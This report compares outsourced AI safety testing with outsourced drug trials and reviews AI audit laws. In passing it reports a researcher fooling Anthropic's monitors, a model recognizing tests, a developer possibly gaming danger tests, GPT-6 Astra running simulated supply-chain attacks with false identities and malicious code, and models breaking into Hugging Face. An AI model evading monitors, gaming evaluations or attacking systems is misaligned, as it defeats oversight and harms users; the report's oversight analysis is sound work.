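The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the work.

OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that it was keeping a holdout set and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

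No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test. The late disclosure still mattered because readers in December thought the test was an outsider's and didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it and had most of the answers.

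A developer would have less reason to inflate the score on a danger test, but early access to the questions could still distort the result. The developer could train the model to refuse those particular questions, so it would look safe on the test but still answer similar questions from a criminal.

### Data workers who use AI

Data suppliers must also make sure that the person they pay does the work. *Inc.* magazine reported in June 2025 that, according to internal documents, contributors to Scale AI's earlier work for Google had submitted gibberish, wrong information and text from a chatbot. In a 2023 study of only 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% had used AI to summarize a text.

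Neither case involved a safety test, so they don't show how common the problem is in safety testing, where it would be especially harmful. If a biologist asks a chatbot to judge whether a model's advice would help make a weapon, the developer is paying for one AI model's opinion of another, and both may make the same mistake. In-house employees could do this too, although their employer can more easily see how they work.

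### One tester's method at many developers

Outsiders can apply the same test at several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. No developer's own team could have done this, because rivals would not have given it access.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also compares models across companies, and it reports that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. If Meta had measured this alone, readers would not have known whether the rate was unusual.

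A flaw in a shared testing method affects every company that relies on it. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of missing a certain danger. If five developers use five unrelated tests, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 100,000 (0.1^5). If all five rely on the same test, the chance is 1 in 10. In practice, in-house tests are partly related, because developers use many of the same public question sets and read the same research.

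Repeating a test elsewhere could expose flaws in it, but this rarely happens. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results from general AI tests. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

Testers have a practical reason to reuse their methods. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, with two specialists trying each one for comparison with a model. That would take 3,200 hours, not counting the time needed to design the tasks. A sensible compromise is for testers to share a core set of tasks and each add some of their own.

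### What outsiders have found

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of an outside test that changed a model. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and compared several versions, some with separate filters that block dangerous requests and some that relied on the model itself to refuse.

SecureBio tested whether an OpenAI model would help people evade biological screening. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected anyway, but the early version lacked a second layer of defense that earlier models had. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings within four days, so even a short test can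 be useful when the tester already has suitable questions and the right versions of the model.

The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent does much of its planning in writing that monitors can read, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to repeat the attack. This makes the weaknesses less immediately dangerous than they first appear.

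Other outside findings do not show that the developer had missed anything. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects in 29.2% of test runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The model invented false identities and inserted malicious code. OpenAI may have already seen similar behavior in its own tests, but the finding was still valuable to the public, which would otherwise have had to wait for OpenAI to report it.

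### Which faults come from outsourcing

| Fault | Does outsourcing cause it? | Do in-house tests share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few days | Partly, because outsiders often get access late | Yes, when a release is close, but staff can start earlier |
| No access to training or the inside of the model | Yes | Rarely |
| Refusal of access | Yes | No |
| Weak elicitation | Partly, when outsiders lack tools, money or advice | Yes |
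| Cheating or test-aware models | No | Yes |
| Wrong answer keys | No, though a long supply chain makes them harder to trace | Yes |
| Hidden funding or ownership of a test | Yes, because readers think the test is an outsider's | No, because readers know the developer ran it |
| One flawed method at many companies | Partly, when companies share a tester | Yes, when they use the same public tests |

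Most of the problems that outsourcing causes come from the developer's decisions about access. The developer could fix them without bringing the work in-house, for example by giving testers earlier access or the versions they ask for. Testing in-house would also solve the access problem, but it would lose the comparisons between companies and the chance that an outsider notices something the staff have overlooked.

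### Records that would let a reader tell

Readers can seldom tell which of these faults affected a particular result. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders provided 16.6% of these details and developers provided none. These were mostly general tests of ability, so the figures may differ for safety tests, but they suggest that outsiders document their tests somewhat better in public.

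A useful report on an AI safety test would include:

- **Access:** the dates on which the tester received each version, the safeguards on each one, and any requests the developer refused.
- **Effort:** the harness, the number of attempts, the cost, and whether performance was still improving when the tester stopped.
- **Questions:** who wrote, checked and paid for them, who had seen the answers, and how many errors a recheck of a random sample found.
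- **Scoring:** how the tester counted refusals and cheating, and what the result would have been under other reasonable rules.
- **Expiry:** the changes to the model or its tools that would make the result out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided and gives an estimate under each of three scoring rules, so a reader who disagrees with METR about how to score cheating can use a different estimate. SecureBio's dated timeline shows that it had the updated versions for only a week before its final report.

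Developers could provide the most informative evidence by running some of the outside testers' tests themselves, on the same version of the model, and publishing both sets of results. If one side regularly found more, the comparison would show that the other side's testing was weaker. Outside testers who regularly found less than in-house teams would need better access or more help.

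## Whether rules and inspections make outsourced testing reliable

Drug regulators have had decades to write rules for outsourced testing. The rules determine who is responsible for a contractor's work, let inspectors examine it and let regulators reject it. The main AI rules that mention outside testers date from 2025 and 2026, and only one of them legally requires an annual audit, starting in 2028.

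### Who is responsible when a sponsor hires a contractor

In the United States, a drug company that sponsors a trial can hand some or all of its legal duties to a contract research organization (CRO), but only in writing. If it hands over only some, the document must describe each one, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* (21 CFR 312.52, 2001). Any duty the document leaves out stays with the sponsor, according to the longer text in LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*. The CRO must follow the regulations for the duties it accepts, and the FDA can act against it as if it were the sponsor.

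For example, a sponsor might hire a CRO to check on 100 clinics but forget to include the reporting of serious side effects in the contract. The FDA can hold the CRO responsible if its staff never visit a clinic, but the sponsor is responsible if a patient there has liver failure and nobody tells the FDA.

Before a trial starts, the sponsor must also tell the FDA which duties it has transferred to the CRO and give the CRO's name and address, under the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 4*.

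These rules apply to trials that need the FDA's permission to give people an investigational drug. Most bioequivalence studies don't need that permission, because they test a copy of a drug already on the market. All seven CROs whose work regulators have rejected since 2011 ran such studies, so 312.52 would seldom have applied to them. The FDA's main power over these CROs is to refuse their data.

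ICH E6, an international guideline written by American, European and Japanese regulators with the drug industry, puts more of the responsibility on the sponsor. Since its first version in 1996, it has held the sponsor ultimately responsible for the quality and integrity of trial data, regardless of the contract. A 2016 revision added that sponsors should oversee the work they contract out, including anything the CRO subcontracts. The 2025 revision refers more broadly to "service providers," such as laboratories and software firms. Under this revision, sponsors should judge whether a provider is suitable before hiring it and have access to information such as the provider's procedures and performance measures.

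The FDA issued the 2025 revision of ICH E6 as guidance that September. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* reminds drug companies that they are responsible for the integrity of their study data, which is consistent with ICH E6.

The FDA applied this principle in the Ketek case when it warned the sponsor over monitoring a CRO had done. The warning made clear who was at fault, but it came about five years after the study.

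### How the FDA checks a contractor's work

Checks on a bioequivalence study often begin with a desk review. Ren describes a study in which a laboratory gave a generic drug and the original to two groups of volunteers, a week apart. The generic's peak concentration was 2.86 times the original's in the first group of 30 volunteers, but only 0.32 times in the second group of 56. The drug company offered to repeat the study at a different contract research organization but didn't explain the reversal.

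When reviewers see a pattern like this, they can ask for a "for-cause" inspection, which is one prompted by a specific suspicion. In this case they also examined every application that relied on the same laboratory, using software that detects odd trends and near-identical curves. They then checked for the reversal in other laboratories' studies of the same product, where its presence might have meant that something about the drug explained it, but they did not find it.

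After an inspection, the FDA puts the site in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the inspectors found nothing objectionable, and "voluntary action indicated" means the site can correct the problems itself. The worst class, "official action indicated," means the site's condition is unacceptable and FDA staff recommend regulatory action.

All of this depends on the laboratory having kept its records. American rules require sponsors to keep trial records for at least two years after the drug's approval, and EU rules require a trial's main file to be kept for 25 years. For bioequivalence studies, American rules also require the testing laboratory to keep some of the pills for at least five years. The FDA introduced this requirement after a scandal in the late 1980s, when some generic makers had secretly submitted the brand-name drug for testing in place of their own. The laboratory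 must hold the pills because a dishonest manufacturer could swap them.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a stored copy of the exact model version that a tester examined, along with the transcripts and the test harness. Someone could then rerun a disputed test years later, even if the developer had since replaced the model. Ideally, someone other than the developer would keep the copy under tight security.

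### What regulators do after rejecting the data

When the FDA decides it can't trust a laboratory run by a contract research organization (CRO), it writes to the CRO and names it in a public notice. Drug companies that relied on the laboratory must repeat their studies at a different CRO, whether their drugs are approved or still under review.

The FDA also changes the rating of approved generics to "BX," meaning it lacks enough data to judge them equivalent to the original drugs. The generics stay on the market and doctors can still prescribe them. But pharmacists generally can't substitute them automatically when a doctor prescribes the brand, and generics depend on such substitution for much of their business.

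The European Union usually goes further and suspends sales. The European Medicines Agency reviews the medicines whose manufacturers relied on the laboratory and recommends which to suspend. The European Commission then makes a decision that binds every member state. A manufacturer can end the suspension by supplying sound data from another source. National authorities can keep a medicine on sale for a time if patients have no good alternative.

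The European approach removes a doubtful drug faster but is more likely to cause shortages. Regulators have found no evidence that the medicines in these cases harmed anyone, so the American approach seems proportionate for most drugs. It is harder to defend for drugs where a small difference in dose matters, because patients may keep taking the generic.

Under both systems, the drug company bears most of the cost, because it has to pay for a new study and loses sales in the meantime. This gives drug companies a good reason to choose their contractors carefully. But the companies' audits have been poor at catching deliberate falsification, so the penalty often falls on a company that couldn't detect the problem.

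The CRO can lose its clients. Cetero filed for bankruptcy in 2012, within a year of the FDA's public action against it, though it may have had other troubles. The individuals responsible often face lighter consequences. The FDA can bar a doctor from running further trials for repeatedly or deliberately submitting false data, but that rule doesn't cover a chemist who switches samples in a contractor's laboratory.

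### India's registration rules

Six of the seven rejected CROs were in India, where the government has gradually tightened its control over CROs. Rules from 2019 required centers that run bioequivalence studies on people to register with the national drug regulator. In September 2024 the government extended this requirement to CROs in general, starting April 1, 2025. Registration lasts five years, and the regulator can inspect a CRO and suspend or cancel its registration.

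The FDA published its notice on Raptim four days before the new rules took effect, so none of the known cases can show whether the rules work. Experience with the older rules is not very encouraging. Synapse was operating under them when Spanish inspectors, not Indian ones, found the problems that led to its rejection.

Registration does give the regulator a list of firms to watch. Indian inspectors can also visit Indian laboratories more cheaply and with less warning than American inspectors can. But the Indian government has an interest in the success of the country's drug exports. When the EU moved to suspend medicines tested by GVK in 2015, India postponed trade talks in protest. Home regulators are therefore useful alongside foreign inspectors, but they are a poor substitute for them.

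### How much of the work inspectors see

The best-known estimate of inspection coverage dates from 2007, when the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The figure is an estimate because the FDA had no complete list of the trials under way. A later report from the same office found that the FDA had inspected 0.7% of foreign sites in 2008.

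The FDA now publishes yearly counts of its inspections, but without the total number of sites, it is hard to tell how far coverage has improved. Coverage was higher in at least one recent trial, the main one for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, where the FDA inspected about 6% of the sites before full approval. That was one of the most closely watched drug trials in history, so ordinary trials probably get less attention.

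A low inspection rate is less worrying if inspectors choose sites well. In a large trial, the FDA can concentrate on the sites with the most patients or the strangest results. One visit to a bioequivalence laboratory can also cover work done for dozens of companies.

But inspectors can visit a laboratory without checking all its studies. If a laboratory has run 50 studies and falsified five of them, an inspector who examines one at random has a 90% chance of picking a genuine one. An inspector who examines ten still has a 31% chance of seeing only genuine studies, and may not recognize a falsified one if it is among the ten. Using software to screen all 50 avoids this problem and is probably the most important recent improvement in the FDA's methods, though it can still miss fraud that leaves no unusual pattern.

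Regulators have also been slow to tell the public. The FDA's notice on Panexcell and Synchron came 22 months after the inspections, nearly as long as the delay at Raptim. The delay at Semler was only about six months.

Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a company deserves a chance to answer an accusation that could destroy it. Meanwhile, other drug companies may keep hiring the laboratory, and pharmacists may keep dispensing the drugs it tested as substitutes. If an AI regulator took 22 months to reject a false test, most people would already have switched to another model.

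### Two readings of the same record

Ren lists the six CROs that the FDA has publicly named over data integrity: Cetero in 2011, Semler in 2016, Panexcell and Synchron in 2021, Synapse in 2024 and Raptim in 2025. The notices have become more frequent. They came at five-year intervals from 2011 to 2021, but the last two were nine months apart.

One explanation is that the FDA has become better at finding fraud, for example by comparing studies from different sponsors, as it did with Raptim's. If so, the rules are working, and more cases are a sign of progress.

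The other explanation is that the penalties do not deter misconduct. Regulators publicly rejected Semler's work in 2016, yet similar cases followed. If public disgrace and lost business were enough to keep laboratories honest, these cases should have become rarer.

The number of fraud cases depends on both the amount of fraud and the chance of catching it, so it isn't enough to tell whether rules and inspections make outsourced testing reliable. For example, 20 of 500 laboratories might be dishonest, and regulators might catch two of them. If only 10 were dishonest some years later, but better software let regulators catch four, the number of cases would double even though fraud had halved.

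The dates of the notices also don't reliably show when the fraud took place. A study that the FDA rejected in 2021 may be many years old, and the laboratory may have falsified it before hearing of Semler. To test whether the notices deter fraud, researchers would need to know how many false studies laboratories produced after each one.

Regulators don't all identify the same cases. GVK, whose studies the EU rejected in 2015, does not appear on the FDA's list. The two regulators may have looked at different studies or applied different standards. Either way, a count based on one regulator's list would miss some cases that others found.

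The record shows that the rules can limit the damage once someone finds a problem. Regulators could identify the affected drugs, demand new studies and stop relying on the laboratory. There is much less evidence that the rules prevent falsification, and the long delays suggest that a dishonest laboratory could expect several profitable years.

The FDA could probably learn more by running the same screening software, with the same settings, on every bioequivalence study submitted since about 2005 and sorting the results by study date. If the share of suspicious studies fell after each public notice, that would be good evidence of deterrence. If it stayed level, the growing number of cases would mostly reflect better detection. Some laboratories may have learned to falsify data in ways the software misses, so the FDA would also need to inspect a random sample of the studies the software didn't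 flag.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois is the first American state to require an independent audit of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

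New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies also lobbied against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

The Illinois audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. Every year it must hire a third party to audit whether it has complied, and the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

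The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes several protections that critics of paid testing have asked for. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods.

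The law's most serious weakness as a check on outside testing is that the auditor doesn't have to test a model. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework. That framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum for how much time those third parties get or which versions of the model they see.

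A developer could therefore make the audit easier to pass by promising less. If its framework promises outsiders 20 business days with a version of the model without safeguards, an auditor can check the dates and report a failure, but almost anything complies with a promise to "seek external input where appropriate." An annual audit might even discourage developers from making specific promises.

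The auditor may also lack records to support its conclusions. The law entitles it to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the developer may restrict taking notes and copying, retaining or removing materials, and may require the auditor to read them on its premises. Although these limits make sense for trade secrets that could be worth billions of dollars, they may leave the auditor with nothing to show how it reached its conclusion if someone later questions the audit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but the report only summarizes the evidence.

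The state would also struggle to check the auditor's work. The developer sends a redacted copy of the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The law gives them no explicit power to inspect the auditor or order a second audit, which the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would allow. But they receive every large developer's report, so they could at least notice if one auditor never found anything wrong.

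Under the act, a developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an independent audit or making a materially false statement about its risks, and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although fraud laws could still apply.

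The federal government may also challenge the law. In January 2026, the US Justice Department set up a group to sue over state AI laws (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The group's targets include laws that the department thinks unconstitutionally regulate trade between states, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Illinois lets a developer meet the state's requirements by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that federal law also requires independent audits.

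### California SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar, except that Illinois requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and describe in it how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

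This requirement is weak but useful. It makes it harder for developers to quietly stop outside testing, and it gives researchers regular information about who tests what. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that exaggerated its testers' independence might break the law. But the law imposes no duties on the testers, and the state can learn little about the quality of their work from a short summary.

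### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains stronger commitments on external testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any.

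The second exception is understandable because there are few specialists, but it could become a loophole. If a developer offered a short testing period and strict publication terms, every good evaluator might decline the job. The code does require a developer without an outside evaluation to take account of the extra uncertainty.

Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them whether or not they sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information.

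The Commission's AI Office receives a report on each of these models. The report includes any available reports from external evaluators and random samples of what the model wrote during each test. These samples are much closer to raw data than a system card is, and officials can use them to check whether a tester scored the answers sensibly. The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

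This rule comes closer to drug regulation than any other AI rule, since one office sees evidence from many developers and can repeat a test. But the office has authority only over developers. If it suspected that a testing firm had been careless, it could question the firm's clients but could not inspect records at the firm's office, as FDA inspectors can at a contract research organization (CRO).

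### The White House Accord

The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI generally (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems.

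The board committee could be the most useful part. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. If an outside auditor reports directly to the directors, executives will find it harder to withhold such a warning from the board.

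On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

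Oddly, the companies' deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor hired that early might give good advice on the standards, but it would then be auditing rules it had helped write.

A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 30 for work that starts in the summer. The wording may also cover evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in, and if so, the accord would change little at those two companies. It could matter more at Meta and Nvidia, which have made no comparable announcement about embedded evaluators.

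Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding." Publicly breaking a promise to the president might still hurt a company. But a weak audit would not break any promise, and the public might never learn that it was weak.

### AI rules compared with drug rules

The table compares these rules with American drug law as of December 2026.

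| | US drug trials | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | In force | Voluntary, but the law behind it is enforceable | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 |
| **Who is responsible?** | The sponsor for the data, the CRO for duties it accepts in writing | The developer, while the lead auditor signs the report | The developer | The developer | The developer, by promise only |
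| **Can an authority inspect the tester?** | Yes | No explicit power | No | No, but it can test the model | No |
| **Must anyone keep raw test records?** | Yes | No, only the audit report | No, only unredacted versions of published documents | The developer keeps documentation and submits samples | No |
| **Is there a penalty for a false report?** | Yes, for the sponsor and the CRO | For the developer's false statements, not the auditor's | For the developer's false statements | For misleading information from the developer | No |
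| **Can anyone compare a tester's work across clients?** | Yes, the FDA | Partly, from redacted reports | Barely, from summaries | Partly, from reports and samples | No |

All four AI rules leave responsibility with the developer, as ICH E6 leaves it with the sponsor. This is sensible, since a developer that could pass the blame to its tester would have less reason to hire a good one. But none of the four has an equivalent of 312.52, which also makes the contractor responsible to the regulator. Under these rules, an outside tester that carelessly clears a dangerous model therefore risks nothing worse than losing clients.

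The most serious gap in these rules may be that none of them makes it easy to compare a tester's work across clients, the method that exposed Raptim. An AI tester might reuse old results or hold one developer to a stricter standard than another, and neither developer would be able to tell. The EU's AI Office is best placed to notice, if the samples it receives identify who ran each test.

Lawmakers could close most of these gaps without copying the whole system of drug regulation. They could require testers to register, keep their transcripts for several years and show them to a government inspector on request. The AI Evaluator Forum already asks testers to be open about their methods in its AEF-1 standard, so the better testers would have little to change. A small nonprofit might struggle with the paperwork, and the developer would have to let testers keep some of its secrets on file.

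### What would show that the rules improve testing

Counting audits, or the problems auditors find, would show little about whether testing is reliable. The number of problems found can rise for good or bad reasons, as it does in drug regulation. In the first years of the Illinois law, a rise in reported failures would probably be a good sign, because it would mean that auditors were looking for failures and felt free to report them. If every report concluded that the developer had substantially complied, readers would have reason to be suspicious.

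Repeat audits would be more informative. The state could pick a few developers at random each year and have a second auditor examine the same records before seeing the first report. If the second auditor regularly found serious failures that the first had missed, the annual audits would not be reliable. The results would be rough, because the law covers only a handful of companies. With four repeat audits a year, annual audits that missed serious failures half the time would still have a 6% chance of looking perfect (0.5^4), assuming each company had a failure to find. Over three years, that chance would fall to about 1 in 4,000.

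Researchers can also record the access outside testers get now, such as the number of days and the model versions, and compare it with the access they get after the Illinois audits begin. If testing periods grew longer mainly at the companies the new rules cover, the rules would be a likely cause. Developers are making voluntary promises at the same time, so the comparison would have to separate companies that changed before a rule applied to them from those that changed afterward.

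Checking whether more time and better access had made the tests more accurate would require someone to know the right answer in advance. A government institute could occasionally give testers a model in which it had hidden a fault, without telling them which model it was, and record how many found the fault. Most medical laboratories in the United States already face a similar check. They have to analyze samples whose contents the examiner knows, and a laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right to do that kind of test.

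If testers found 40% of planted faults before a rule took effect and 70% afterward, that would be direct evidence of better testing, provided the faults were equally hard to find. Comparing each tester's scores would also show which ones were improving. An authority could publish the scores, so that a developer choosing a weak tester would have to explain why.
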